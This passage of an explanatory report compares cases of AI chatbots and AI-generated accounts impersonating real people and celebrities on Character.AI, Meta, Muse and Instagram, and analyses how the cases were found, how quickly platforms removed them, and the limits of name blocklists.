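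Other Instagram accounts have used celebrities' faces without putting their names in the username. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, described @ayannasoblack, an account for an AI-generated woman who appeared in pictures with the wrestlers John Cena and Dwayne "The Rock" Johnson. A set of three images with Cena received over 3.2 million likes. 404 Media reported that similar accounts posted fake pictures of their personas in bed with celebrities to direct viewers to a site selling nude images. The celebrities had not consented, and the accounts did not disclose that the pictures were made with AI.

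A username check would miss such a case, though face matching on the posts might recognise Cena. But real photographs of fans with celebrities are common on Instagram, so the platform would also have to determine whether AI made the picture.

### Comparing the cases

The last column assumes that the person's full name, or stage name, was already on the list.

| Case | Name | Likeness | How it came to light | Removal | Would a name match have caught it? |
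|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Crecente, Character.AI, 2024 | Her own name | Yes | Her family discovered it | Soon after a public outcry | Probably |
| Sewell Setzer, three personas, Character.AI, 2025 | His name, perhaps varied | Picture | His mother and her lawyers | Within about a day | Probably, with fuzzy matching |
| Sewell Setzer, fourth persona | First name only | Picture | The lawyers' search | Chat disabled within about a day, listing still visible | Not without many false positives |
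| Celebrity chatbots, Meta, 2025 | Celebrities' names | Generated pictures | Reuters' investigation | About a dozen shortly before publication | Yes, but labelled parodies were allowed |
| Vanniall, Muse, 2026 | Stage name in the chat, then a "fictional" copy | Generated pictures | Vanniall tested it herself | No published persona to remove | Only by checking the conversation |
| miagoth_, Instagram, 2026 | Full name plus an underscore | AI-generated pictures | Viral post and complaints | Within about two days of press coverage | Yes, but fan accounts were allowed |
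| @ayannasoblack, Instagram | No celebrity name | AI-generated pictures | Reporters | Unclear | No |

Most of these personas used a plain name or something very close to it, but they probably got through for different reasons. Crecente's name was probably missing from the blocklist. Setzer's may have been missing too, or Character.AI may have listed it in a form that did not match the variations. Swift was too famous to overlook, so Meta either wasn't checking names or was allowing the matches through. In Goth's case, the company left the account online despite several complaints. A longer list or better matching would help much only in the Crecente and Setzer cases.

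### What reporters are likely to miss

Imitators probably use plain names less often than these cases suggest. Garcia's lawyers found the Setzer personas by searching the app, and reporters looking for a celebrity would naturally start with the celebrity's name. Those searches tend to miss personas with indirect names, such as "The Eras Tour Singer".

Suppose a platform has 100 imitations, 50 with plain names and 50 with disguised ones. If reporters find 80% of the plain names but only 10% of the disguised ones, they will find 40 plain names and 5 disguised ones. Plain names will make up 89% of the published cases, although they are half of the imitations. These numbers are invented, but a large difference between the two rates is plausible, because Lee and Joseph's list of names also missed many fandom personas.

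The sample also favours newsworthy cases, since reporters are more likely to cover an imitation of Taylor Swift or of a teenager at the centre of a lawsuit than a persona of someone's former classmate. Muse conversations are even harder to count because they are private. Vanniall investigated only because fans had told her about their own chatbot conversations.

Despite this bias, the cases are good evidence that Character.AI and Meta did not reliably block plain names. If they had, reporters would not have kept finding personas that used them, however they searched. The cases are still poor evidence of how many imitators would switch to disguises if plain names were blocked.

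### How quickly platforms acted

The removal times look short mainly because they are measured from when someone important complains. Character.AI took down three of the Setzer personas within about a day of their discovery, after hearing from his family's lawyers and the press. Meta removed the Goth account once the story had become international news, but had not answered her representatives' earlier complaints. An ordinary user who reports a persona should probably expect a slower response. The persona that Kieserman and colleagues reported to Character.AI was still online months later.

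These times also leave out the period before anyone complained. The Meta employee's chatbots had already attracted millions of interactions when Reuters began testing, and "miagoth_" had about a million followers. A platform could have used those numbers to choose what to review first, since an account or persona that resembles a famous name is more urgent to review when it has a large audience.

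Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, concluded in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* that Meta should treat AI-generated impersonation as a sign that the person depicted had not consented. Under its existing approach, Meta looked for such signs in reports from the police, the media or survivors' representatives. The board thought the change would particularly help people who aren't public figures, because they would not have to report every image themselves.

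The recommendation concerns sexual images, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary celebrity chatbot. It could help in cases like Vanniall's if Meta applied the same principle to conversations. But Meta would still have to recognise that the character was based on a real person, even when a user called it fictional.
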